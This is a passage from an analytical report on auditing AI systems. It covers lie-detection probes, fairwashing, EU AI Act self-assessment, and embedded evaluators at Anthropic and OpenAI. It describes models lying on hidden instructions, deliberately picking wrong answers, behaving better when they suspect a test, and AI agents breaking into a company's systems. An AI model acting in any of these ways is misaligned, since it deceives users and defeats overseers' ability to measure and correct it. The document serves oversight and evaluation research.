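The third task used four real language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. The recorded conversations came from an existing collection in which users asked whether simple statements were true, such as "Bishkek is a city." In some of them, the model had a hidden instruction to deceive the user. The probe received the question and the reply, but not the instruction, and predicted whether the reply was a lie. The table gives the AUROC for the largest probe, averaged over the four models and all 64 runs.

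| What the probe received | 100 conversations | 3,000 conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Question and reply | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| Also the model's word probabilities | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| Also one hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Also five more hidden layers | 0.94 | 0.99 |

Access to one hidden layer improved an auditor's results more than a thirtyfold increase in data did. An auditor with 100 conversations and one hidden layer scored 0.92, while one with 3,000 conversations and no hidden layers did slightly worse, at 0.90. Access to further layers added little.

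The averages hide differences between the models. For Mistral's model, 3,000 conversations without hidden layers scored higher (0.88) than 100 with one layer (0.85). For Qwen's model, they scored lower (0.88 against 0.98). A rule that suited one model could therefore require too much or too little access for another.

The probes did much worse on other kinds of lie. Goyal and colleagues tested the probes with full access and the most training data on conversations where, for example, the user announced a harmful purpose and the model denied knowing something it knew. The average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. When a model deliberately picked the wrong option in a multiple-choice question, the probes for two of the models did no better than guessing. Extra training data slightly lowered the average on new kinds of lie, which had been about 0.70 with 100 conversations.

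The probes had probably learned, in part, to recognise the instruction to lie. They never received its text, but the language model had processed it, which affected the hidden layers. An auditor who reported the 0.99 would be accurate about lies told on request, but the main concern is lies a model tells without being instructed to.

### Why a correct average can rest on false answers

Suppose an auditor sends the lender 1,000 applications from each group. The model would approve 500 from group A and 350 from group B, an impact ratio of 0.70. Before replying, the lender falsifies 50 of the 2,000 answers by changing group B refusals to approvals. The auditor then counts 400 approvals for group B and calculates a ratio of 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.80, which satisfies the four-fifths rule. The error comes from the false answers, so sending another 10,000 applications would only give a more precise estimate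 of the lender's false ratio.

Researchers call this fairwashing. Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing*, prove that an auditor cannot detect it if all the answers come through one channel that the company controls. They propose adding a second source that the company does not control, such as the website its customers use.

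The lender's auditor could take 25 of the 400 approvals in group B and submit the same applications again as an ordinary customer. One in eight of the 400 approvals is false, so the chance of including at least one false approval is about 97%, and a refusal on the website would expose it. This assumes that the model always gives the same answer to the same application and that the lender does not recognise the auditor. The test would also be hard to do with loans because lenders check identities and credit files, so the auditor would probably need volunteers.

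Two sources rarely match perfectly even when the company is honest, so the auditor has to estimate how many mismatches to expect. In a simulation by Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, a model that predicted whether people had high incomes had an impact ratio of 0.24 for women, and the company had to change about 32% of women's negative results to appear to pass. The auditor guessed each person's sex from their first name and was right 94.2% of the time. The auditor used 127 of 750 queries for cross-checks and caught the company 70% of the time. The company must have no say in estimating how often the guesses are wrong, because it could overstate the error rate to explain away the mismatches.

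An auditor can also bring test cases with known correct answers. If a company changes its model's answers to look fair, the model usually looks less accurate, and a large enough drop is suspicious. Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025) show in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* that this check fails if the company knows the test cases, because it can then choose answers that look both fair and accurate. NIST's secret test photographs also protect against this. Even secret cases leave some room for cheating, because unmanipulated models also make mistakes and the auditor has to tolerate a normal number of them.

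Some evidence suggests that official data can differ from what users see. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues cite inconsistencies in data that Meta gave to researchers, and the revised version of the earlier paper cites differences between TikTok's official data service and its public site during the 2024 European elections. Such differences can come from ordinary errors, so they do not prove that either company meant to deceive, but they show that the auditor needs something to compare the official data with.

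Buyers of language models have a similar problem. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that some providers switch to weaker or compressed models when their systems are overloaded, without telling the evaluator. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) offers a statistical check that compares a service's outputs with those of a trusted copy. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied this check to resellers of well-known models and found outputs that differed from the official ones, but it warns that passing the check does not certify a service as honest. According to *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025), output text alone often cannot reveal a compressed model, and a provider could recognise standard test questions and send only those to the genuine model. The paper suggests using hardware that can prove which model it ran, but the provider would have to agree to install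 it.

### The argument over black-box audits

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argues that a black-box tester can show that a fault exists but can rarely rule one out. There are too many inputs to try them all, so the result depends on which ones the tester thought of. A developer who knows the tests can correct the model's answers to them and leave the underlying fault in place.

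Casper and colleagues give the example of a language model that may flatter users by agreeing with their politics. A black-box tester can only collect replies and look for flattery. A white-box tester can check the model's internal numbers for information about whether a user is conservative or liberal. If there is none, the model has no basis for this flattery, which is stronger evidence against it than any number of neutral replies. Casper and colleagues add that weak audits can do harm by creating unwarranted trust in a system.

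Cen and Alur (2024) argue in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that every auditor should get at least black-box access. Sarah Cen is also one of the three researchers behind the 2026 experiment. Black-box access keeps the company's code and data private, costs less than an inspection, and lets auditors run the same test on models of completely different design. Cen and Alur accept that it cannot show what developers intended or whether developers followed good practice, and that some audits need more access. They also say that black-box evidence can be definitively attributed to the AI system, but this is true only if the answers come unaltered from the system in use.

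The experiment supports Cen and Alur on measuring bias and Casper and colleagues on checking honesty, but it leaves much of the Casper paper's argument untested. The simulated auditors could read a model's layers, but they could not use its weights to search for inputs that cause errors, retrain it to bring out hidden abilities, or examine its training data. The AutoAttack retests of image classifiers, which relied mainly on white-box searches, are better evidence on finding inputs that cause errors.

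### Trade secrets and secure access

Companies have good reason to keep a model's weights secret. A competitor with a copy could use the model without paying for the training, and a criminal could remove its safeguards. Black-box access also carries risks. Goyal and colleagues cite research in which outsiders used ordinary queries to extract training data and work out a model's characteristics.

Casper and colleagues describe three ways to give auditors more access while the model stays within the company. First, the auditor can send a program to the company's servers, which run it on the model and return only the results. Before that, the auditor could develop the program on a mock version of the model. Second, the auditor can work in a secure room at the company's offices, much as international inspectors visit nuclear sites. Third, contracts can add confidentiality duties and rules on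 conflicts of interest, as they do for financial auditors. They also point out that AI companies regularly recruit each other's researchers, who may take more useful knowledge to a competitor than an auditor would.

As of January 2026, outside evaluators had not yet tried white-box access on closed models, according to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026). The first of the three arrangements also has the weakness that fairwashing exploits, because the company runs the server and could load a different model onto it. An on-site auditor can at least ask to see the system that serves customers and compare it with the one being tested.

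An auditor who only wants the lender's impact ratio should therefore spend little effort negotiating for access to the model's layers. It would be better to ask for every decision from a period the auditor chooses and check a random sample against the letters applicants received. If the lender will not allow this check, the auditor needs access to the working system or should state in the report that the ratio is based on the lender's unverified records.

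## The European Union lets most providers assess themselves

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets requirements for AI in high-risk uses, which include sorting CVs and scoring credit, according to the European Commission's *AI Act*. Before selling such a system, the provider has to carry out a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the requirements. For hiring, credit and most other listed uses, the provider does this assessment itself. A lender that builds its own credit model counts as both provider and deployer, so it will not have to negotiate with an outside auditor.

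None of this is compulsory yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses on the Act's list, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by other EU safety law, such as medical devices. A system on the market by the relevant date is exempt unless its design changes significantly, and so are further copies of the same model. A CV screener that goes on sale in November 2027 could therefore stay on sale for years without any assessment, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

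### What the provider has to show

Article 10 requires the provider to examine its data for biases that could endanger people, harm their fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, and to take appropriate steps against them. The data must also represent the people on whom deployers will use the system. The article does not specify how to measure bias or how much is acceptable.

Article 9 requires providers to test against metrics and thresholds they have set beforehand. This makes it harder for them to pick a measure that favours their system after seeing the results, although they still choose the metrics and thresholds themselves.

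Testing for bias by ethnicity, religion or health requires data that EU privacy law generally forbids companies to process. The original Act made an exception for providers of high-risk systems. The 2026 amendment moved it to a new Article 4a and extended it to deployers and to providers of other AI systems, so a bank that buys its credit model can now use such data to test it. The processing must be strictly necessary. According to Cooley, Parliament and Council restored this threshold after the Commission had proposed a looser one. The amendment creates no duty to look for bias, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) points out. Companies did not need the exception to test for bias by sex or age, because these are not specially protected categories.

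Two safeguards in Article 4a protect applicants' privacy but could make it hard for anyone other than the provider to recalculate a bias figure. The first bars other parties from receiving or accessing the sensitive data. Read literally, it would stop a provider from showing applicants' ethnicity to an outside auditor, though lawyers may argue that an auditor working on the provider's instructions is not another party. The second requires the provider to delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. An inspector who arrives two years later might find the reported ratio but not the records behind it.

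Article 15 requires a system to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness throughout its life, and to withstand errors and deliberate attacks such as poisoned training data or altered inputs. The provider declares the system's accuracy and the metric used to measure it in the instructions for use. Epic, for example, could have declared its score of 0.76 to 0.83 for the first sepsis model, measured against billing codes.

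The explainability duties mostly concern the deployer's staff. Article 13 requires that they be able to interpret the output and use it properly. The instructions must include information that helps explain outputs "where applicable" and describe performance on particular groups "when appropriate". Article 14 requires a design that lets people understand the system's limits, avoid trusting it too much, and override or stop it. Neither article requires anyone to test whether an explanation is faithful or whether loan officers decide better with one. Another article gives people a right to an explanation from the deployer, which overlaps with the right the Court of Justice upheld against Dun & Bradstreet.

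The provider records all this in technical documentation, whose contents Annex IV lists. The documentation describes the system's design, where the data came from, and how the provider labelled and cleaned them. It also covers the metrics, possible discriminatory effects, and test reports dated and signed by the people responsible. The provider keeps the documentation for ten years and shows it to the authorities on request. The public sees only a shorter entry in an EU database, usually with the instructions for use.

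### Who carries out the assessment

For hiring and credit, the provider follows a procedure called internal control:

1. It verifies that its quality management system, meaning its procedures for design, testing, data and so on, complies with the Act.
2. It examines its own technical documentation to judge whether the AI system meets the requirements.
3. It verifies that its design process and its plan for monitoring the system after sale match the documentation.

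The provider then signs a declaration of conformity and attaches the CE mark. Internal control adds no new test of the model, so it is no more reliable than the tests already in the file. The provider has to repeat the procedure after a substantial modification.

Other systems go to a notified body, an assessor, usually a private company, that a member state has designated for the purpose.

| System | Who assesses it | Who chooses the assessor |
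|---|---|---|
| Hiring, credit, education and most other listed uses | The provider | Nobody; there is no outside assessor |
| Biometrics, such as face recognition, where the provider has fully applied harmonised standards | The provider or a notified body | The provider |
| Other biometrics | A notified body | The provider |
| Biometrics for police, immigration or asylum authorities, when they need outside assessment | A public supervisory authority | The law |
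| AI in medical devices and some other regulated products | Whoever assesses the product, often a notified body | The manufacturer, where product law requires a notified body |

A sepsis alarm sold in Europe would probably count as a medical device and need assessment by a notified body. But adding AI to a product does not by itself require outside assessment. If product law lets a manufacturer assess itself by following harmonised standards, the manufacturer can still do so as long as it also applies standards or official specifications that cover all the Act's requirements for the AI. The amendment removed machinery from this scheme, and the Commission must add equivalent requirements to machinery law by August 2028.

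A notified body has more access than most of the hired auditors in earlier cases had. It can obtain the training and test data, demand further evidence, and run its own tests if the provider's do not satisfy it. It may see the model's parameters only after other reasonable means have failed. It therefore starts with black-box tests, which are better suited to checking selection rates than to finding inputs that cause errors.

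Providers also decide whether their system is high-risk. A tool on the list can be exempt if, for example, it performs only a narrow procedural task, but never if it profiles people. New York's employers exempt themselves in much the same way, but in Europe the provider must document its reasoning and register the system. The Commission had proposed dropping the registration, according to Cooley, but Parliament and Council kept a simplified version, which will at least let researchers count the exemptions.

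### How independent notified bodies are

Under Article 31, a notified body must be independent of the provider, its competitors and anyone else with an economic interest in the system. Its managers and assessors may not take part in designing, marketing or using high-risk AI, or sell consultancy that might compromise their judgement. A national authority checks that the body meets these requirements before designating it, and monitors it afterwards. New York has looser requirements for bias auditors, who don't need approval from any authority.

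But the provider can choose any notified body designated for its type of system, and pays the fee. This is still a commissioned audit by a licensed firm, as the audits in Gujarat were.

Under one change in the European Union's amendment, the Commission chooses who assesses certain AI systems, though the provider still pays the assessor directly. The change applies when a system needs outside assessment and the provider either built it on its own general-purpose model or runs it as part of a very large online platform. The Commission entrusts the work to a notified body, which acts on its behalf and can lose the job immediately if it performs badly. Because the provider doesn't choose the body, the body has no incentive to please the provider in order to be hired again. The rule will probably apply to few systems, since it excludes regulated products and most listed uses need no outside assessor.

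The amendment also shows how short Europe is of assessors. It lets notified bodies already approved for products such as medical devices assess the AI in those products before they are designated under the Act, provided an authority has checked their independence and competence. These bodies have until 28 January 2028 to apply for designation.

### Standards decide what counts as a sufficient test

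Harmonised standards are supposed to specify how large a difference between groups a provider may accept under Article 10. The European Commission asked two private standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards covering Articles 9 to 15. The Commission reviews each published standard against the law, as its *General FAQ* explains, and then cites it in the EU's Official Journal. A provider that follows a cited standard gets a presumption of conformity, which means authorities treat the provider as meeting the requirements the standard covers unless they can show otherwise.

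In practice, the bias standard will determine what counts as a sufficient bias test. If it requires only that good payers have equal chances, the lender passes with 0.75 for both groups, but if it also requires selection rates, the lender has to account for the 0.70.

StandICT.eu's *prEN 18283 AI Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias* describes the draft's scope as bias in data and in models, including bias "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification". If that wording remains in the final standard, providers could have considerable influence over what counts as bias, although the scope also refers to the context of the Act.

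The standards are very late. CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced that a small group would finish six of the most delayed drafts, aiming to have the standards ready by the end of 2026. Only EN 18286, on quality management, is finished so far. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presented it in July. It has carried legal weight since 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert. All the other standards were still in development that month, so there is no harmonised standard for bias or robustness. The drafts listed by Luxembourg's Portail Qualité include one on cybersecurity and one on measuring the accuracy of computer vision.

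If the standards are not ready by December 2027, the Commission can issue its own specifications. If neither exists, a face recognition company would need an outside assessment by a notified body, because it can assess itself only by applying the standards or specifications. A credit-scoring company would still assess itself, with less guidance and using measures of its choice.

Choosing a measure of fairness means choosing between people's interests, and companies can more easily than charities pay staff to sit on the committees that draft standards. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory complained about the process to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU’s AI standards process faces probe* (2025). The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, found no maladministration in her decision of 25 November, *How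 the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), and noted that the Commission reviews the substance of standards before approving them. She still made a non-binding suggestion that the Commission press the standards bodies to be more open, which her office publicised in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

### Certifying a management system

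Companies can already obtain a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for managing AI within an organisation. The company chooses and pays the certifier. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets rules for certifiers, including what their auditors must know about AI. It builds on general rules that forbid certifiers from selling advice on management systems. ISO/IEC 42001 is not a harmonised standard under the Act, so the certificate does not create a presumption of conformity with it.

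The certifier checks that the lender has a procedure for bias testing, has made somebody responsible for it, and keeps records showing that staff follow it. This does not test the model itself. If the procedure requires an impact ratio of at least 0.65 and the lender's model passes with 0.70, the certifier can correctly conclude that the procedure works as written without scoring any applicants. EN 18286 has the same limit because it also sets requirements for an organisation's procedures.

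Such an audit can still find real faults. For example, a certifier who compared promised repairs with completed ones might well have noticed that JPMorgan's trading office had never finished automating its spreadsheets.

### Is self-assessment good enough?

The best argument for self-assessment is that Europe has too few outside assessors to replace it. Under the Act, the Commission can extend notified-body assessment to hiring, credit and the other listed uses, but it must consider whether those bodies have the capacity. Sending them every CV-screening system in 2027 would probably cause delays or hasty approvals. It would also be expensive for small companies, and the assessors would have no agreed bias test to apply.

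Defenders can also point to enforcement after sale. National market surveillance authorities (for a bank's credit model, the financial supervisor) can demand the system's documentation and data, and its source code if those are not enough. Providers that breach their duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company. New York's fines are far smaller. Equality bodies can obtain documents through the surveillance authority and ask it to arrange a test if the documents are insufficient.

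These powers have an effect only if regulators use them, and New York's enforcers mostly waited for complaints. A European inspector who does examine a system's file will mainly see the tests the builder thought of. In that file, a robustness score from a weak search for errors, like those Croce and Hein exposed, would look as good as a sound one.

Surveillance authorities could reduce this weakness without waiting for more notified bodies. Each year they could pick a few dozen self-assessed systems at random and repeat the bias and robustness tests on new data, as engineers did with emissions readings in Gujarat. The Act lets them do this but sets no minimum number of retests.

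## Independent assessors inside the leading AI companies

Europe's duties for high-risk AI do not begin until December 2027, but two leading AI companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, have voluntarily let outside assessors work in their offices. These assessors mainly look for models that might deceive their developers or escape control, which has little to do with testing for bias, such as whether a lender treats two groups alike. However, the assessors and the companies have published many of the terms of their arrangements, so outsiders can judge how independent a tester can be inside the organisation it tests.

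In the summer of 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development. In September, after this accident, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside assessors "employee-like" access, and Sam Altman of OpenAI soon promised the same.

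### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic chose METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the most capable AI models, as one of its independent evaluators. Six METR employees have company equipment, desks and internal tools, with access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk teams, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Under the terms in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company cannot veto what METR publishes. It can require METR to remove information in categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and model designs, and it decides what belongs in each category. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. Anthropic's other evaluators, SecureBio and Accenture, have less access and narrower rights to publish.

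These terms are better than the earlier ones, under which Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed part of Anthropic's August risk report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could have blocked that whole review, although it removed nothing, and the reviewers had only the internal version of the report to work from.

In its first assessment with deep access, METR estimated how much faster Anthropic was improving its models than before. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks on it, held about 15 interviews and examined internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that the models' ability at well-defined tasks was probably improving about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October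 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the figure were 1.3 times or 3 times.

The access revealed a difference between the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report that no outsider could have found. In the public version, Anthropic described a significant speed-up of its research from AI that fell short of a doubling. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was a factor of just under two, and the company considered a higher figure plausible. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. In a separate review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

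Readers have to take much of this on trust. For this assessment, Anthropic could remove any non-public information, a wider right than the one it described in October. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the evidence could help other developers, which is believable, since it included estimates of algorithmic progress. METR did publish a table of what it had seen but could not discuss.

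Midway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. Nothing suggests that the result would have been embarrassing, but a company that can withdraw questions can avoid unwelcome findings without censoring them.

METR received free use of Anthropic's models but no payment. It acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work.

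*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw. His more serious objection seems to be that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but a bank cannot dismiss its examiners. Anthropic plans to propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence.

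### Four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, names four assessors, all of whom OpenAI chose. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes many of the terms.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six staff for four months; selected models, training data and monitoring records | Two reports; OpenAI may request redaction of confidential evidence |
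| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | Versions of the model saved during the run, and records of its behaviour | Its own report; OpenAI may redact confidential information |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests detect deception and manipulation | Six weeks; a handful of models, including their raw written reasoning | Its own report, but nothing about models used only inside OpenAI |
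| Goodfire | Training problems visible in a model's internal workings | Researchers who work inside OpenAI | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers; some findings for the public |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of these agreements. Transluce, a nonprofit, takes no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing and approves which Transluce staff take part. OpenAI can also ask Transluce to delay publication. Transluce can request more access during the pilot and will publish which requests OpenAI refuses.

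The ban on discussing internal models is a large exception. Transluce could not tell the public if it found that an unreleased model deceived its users. But the unredacted report goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so people above the model's builders would still learn of the finding.

Apollo Research agreed not to publish anything it learns in conversation with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. This protects OpenAI from rumours, but an engineer's warning is often the only evidence of a problem at first. If OpenAI declines to confirm a statement, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right to explain the conditions of its work essential.

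Critics think the access falls well short of Altman's promise. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says that only two of the assessors seem free to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. Apollo has to involve OpenAI before talking substantively with any employee who is not on an approved list. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to talk to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Transluce itself says that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

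Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's work looks much like contract work for OpenAI, and cites a report that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire declined. Goodfire's findings may well make OpenAI's models safer, but as evidence for outsiders they deserve about as much weight as OpenAI's own tests.

Even these limited terms go well beyond those of the outside inquiry into the Hugging Face breach, in which three researchers had six days to answer seven agreed questions. That is at most 18 working days in total, compared with nearly 140 for METR's assessment at Anthropic. Such an inquiry can check a company's account of known events, but it is unlikely to identify questions that should have been on the agreed list.

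### The White House Accord

In September 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that includes working with independent external auditors or evaluators. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. The minimum standards for internal controls that the auditors would check against are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the hiring deadline.

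Professional auditors object that the Accord has no rules for auditors. They sell audits, and strict entry rules would tend to favour established firms like theirs, but the objection is still a good one. OpenAI presents its four pilots as meeting its commitments under the Accord, and Mowshowitz finds that plausible, although the pilots range from Apollo's four-month investigation to something close to consultancy.

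State law does little to make AI companies hire outside evaluators. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in effect since January 2026, requires large developers to disclose how they use such evaluators but does not require them to hire any.

### Rules for assessors

*Frontier AI Auditing*, which Miles Brundage and dozens of others published in January 2026, proposes many of the missing rules. Auditors would disclose their financial relationships with the companies and observe cooling-off periods when moving to or from them. The rules would also limit how much equity auditors hold in a company they audit and how much they depend on any one client. An auditor that gets most of its income from one lender has a strong financial reason not to fail that lender's model, even if it owns no shares.

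Standard terms would make it harder for companies to shop around for a lenient auditor. A supervisory body, modelled on the one that oversees US accounting firms, could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Some of the paper's contributors work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so they are partly proposing rules for their own field.

The paper also calls for alternatives to having the audited company pay. METR and Transluce worked without a fee, but Northeastern University's auditors had rejected unpaid work at pymetrics because it would limit auditing to people with other funding. A common pool like Gujarat's would avoid both direct payment by the audited company and unpaid work, but no AI company has yet paid into one.

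Four "AI Assurance Levels" are meant to tell readers how much an auditor took on trust:

- At level 1, which the paper considers the best of current practice, the auditor relies heavily on the company's information and mainly assesses a particular system. The paper recommends this as a baseline for developers of the most capable models.
- Level 2 requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader look at the company. The paper recommends it as a near-term goal for the leaders.
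- Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. At level 4, the auditor could rule out significant deception by the company.

METR's work at Anthropic has some features of level 2, since it used internal data and interviews, but it covered only one question and Anthropic could refuse requests. Transluce's pilot looks closer to level 1. Neither could rule out that a company had prepared a special model for the assessors.

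Transluce will describe its working conditions using AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for minimum operating conditions. If other assessors do the same, readers will be able to compare the terms of a six-week pilot with those of an eleven-week one without piecing them together from blog posts. They will not be able to judge the quality of the tests from these descriptions alone.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of auditing is premature. There is no settled method for measuring whether an AI system would try to undermine human control, and companies rarely make claims precise enough for an auditor to verify. New York's bias auditors, by contrast, had a prescribed ratio to calculate. Cotra wants the evidence to be public so that other researchers can develop better methods. Anthropic's redactions hinder that work even if METR's judgement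 was sound.

### Models that suspect a test

A language model can often detect signs of testing and may then behave better than usual. Apollo Research lists this "evaluation awareness" as one of three reasons testing a finished model is not enough. The other two are that serious harm can happen inside the company before release, and that much of the risk depends on the company's procedures rather than the model.

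Suppose a model breaks its rules in 5% of ordinary tasks but only 0.5% of tasks it believes to be tests, and it suspects 90% of the tests. An assessor would measure

0.9 × 0.5% + 0.1 × 5% = 0.95%

which is less than a fifth of the true rate.

An assessor can make the tests look more like ordinary work or examine records of ordinary work. Apollo plans to examine such records at OpenAI for signs that models tried to subvert safeguards during internal use. Reading a model's written reasoning also helps, because the assessor has reason to discount a result if the model described the task as artificial. But the planted-hint experiments showed that models often leave out what influenced them, so the absence of such a remark does not prove that the model treated the task as real.

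The problem can also affect bias tests. A simple credit model that multiplies income and debt by fixed weights treats a test applicant like any other. But a language model that reads CVs might recognise a test if it receives two identical CVs under different names in the same prompt, and treat them more equally than it would in real use. Copies of real applications, sent one at a time with the employer's own instructions, would be harder to recognise as a test.

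### AI auditors with the same blind spots

Assessors increasingly use AI to review evidence. METR used its free access to Anthropic's models mostly for data analysis. A person can check such calculations by rerunning them, so the risk of relying on the models was probably small. The risk would be much greater if an assessor asked a company's model to find deception in transcripts written by the same model.

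Ghanem and Al-Bander model this risk. Suppose a system and its AI auditor each miss 20% of faults of some kind, and write p for that share and ρ for the correlation between their misses. Then

share of faults that both miss = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

With no correlation, both miss the same 4% of the faults. With a correlation of 0.5, they both miss 12%, and with perfect correlation they both miss 20%, so the auditor finds no additional faults.

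Hiring more auditors of the same kind helps less than one might expect. Under the model, n auditors are worth

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. At a correlation of 0.5, three auditors are worth 1.5 and ten are worth about 1.8. No number of them would be worth more than two. If the shared components alone cause both system and auditor to miss 10% of faults, even a hundred auditors with those components would leave that 10% undetected. A single auditor with independent misses would reduce it to 4%.

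Choosing a model from another company only partly solves the problem. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite research in which nine AI judges from seven model families were worth only about two independent votes. They also cite an older experiment in which 27 versions of a program, written separately to the same specification, failed together far more often than expected by chance. Some faults are hard to see, and human reviewers may miss them too.

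Ghanem and Al-Bander model a typical internal audit of an AI agent, in which a human team works with a second agent from the same model family and with logs that the provider controls. They calculate that this audit would find 5.9% of the faults it could in principle detect. The figure depends on assumptions, including that 90% of the second agent's misses come from shared causes, so it is weak evidence of how real audits perform. It is still a good reason to have a person, or at least a different model, repeat the checks on which a conclusion depends.

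### How much of this work covers bias

None of the arrangements at Anthropic and OpenAI is designed to measure whether outcomes differ between groups of people. They cover robustness better, at least against deliberate misbehaviour. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, had already spent three weeks testing how OpenAI monitors its own agents, and found vulnerabilities. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected live systems, but METR has not verified this.

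These assessments cover explainability only indirectly. Apollo will examine whether a model's reasoning would reveal an attempt at subversion, and Transluce will read raw reasoning. Both touch on whether that reasoning is faithful, but they are meant to help developers keep control of a model. Neither helps an applicant find out whether the reason given in a refusal letter is true.

The proposals for future audits have a similar emphasis. *Frontier AI Auditing* names four kinds of risk: misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of models or data, and social effects such as addiction to AI. An auditor could treat a biased decision as unintended behaviour, but would have to choose to look for bias.

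Other outsiders do more of the bias testing, mostly without working inside the companies. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) reviewed 186 reports that developers published when releasing models and 183 evaluations from after release. Developers' own reporting on bias was sparse and had declined over time, while academics, nonprofits and other outside evaluators covered bias more broadly and rigorously. Working from outside is less of a handicap for comparing how a system treats different groups than it would be for detecting lies.

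A lender that builds its credit process on an OpenAI model should therefore not take METR's presence at OpenAI as evidence of how that process treats applicants. METR will be studying a training run and will not have seen the lender's instructions to the model, its approval cut-off or the applicants it rejects.

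## A worked file of test evidence for a board

The lender's board of directors has to decide what to do with the test results for its credit model, whoever runs the tests. The directors can approve the model, restrict it to certain decisions, order a repair or stop using it. They will probably spend half an hour on the question, and few of them could check the calculations, so their decision depends heavily on how the findings are presented to them.

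### What the law expects of directors

Many large US companies are incorporated in Delaware, so its courts have done much to define a director's duty of oversight. Shareholders of a Delaware company can bring a Caremark claim, named after a 1996 case. The claim can succeed if the directors never tried in good faith to set up a system for reporting the company's main risks to them, or if they had one and knowingly ignored its warnings.

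The Caremark case most relevant to AI testing is *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019). It followed a 2015 listeria outbreak, caused by Blue Bell Creameries' ice cream, that killed three people. Shareholders alleged that the board had no food-safety committee and no procedure for regular food-safety reports, according to Midpage's summary of the case. The board's minutes recorded no discussion of repeated positive tests for listeria. The Delaware Supreme Court let the claim proceed. If the shareholders were right, Blue Bell's tests had worked, but the company had no regular way of getting the results to its board.

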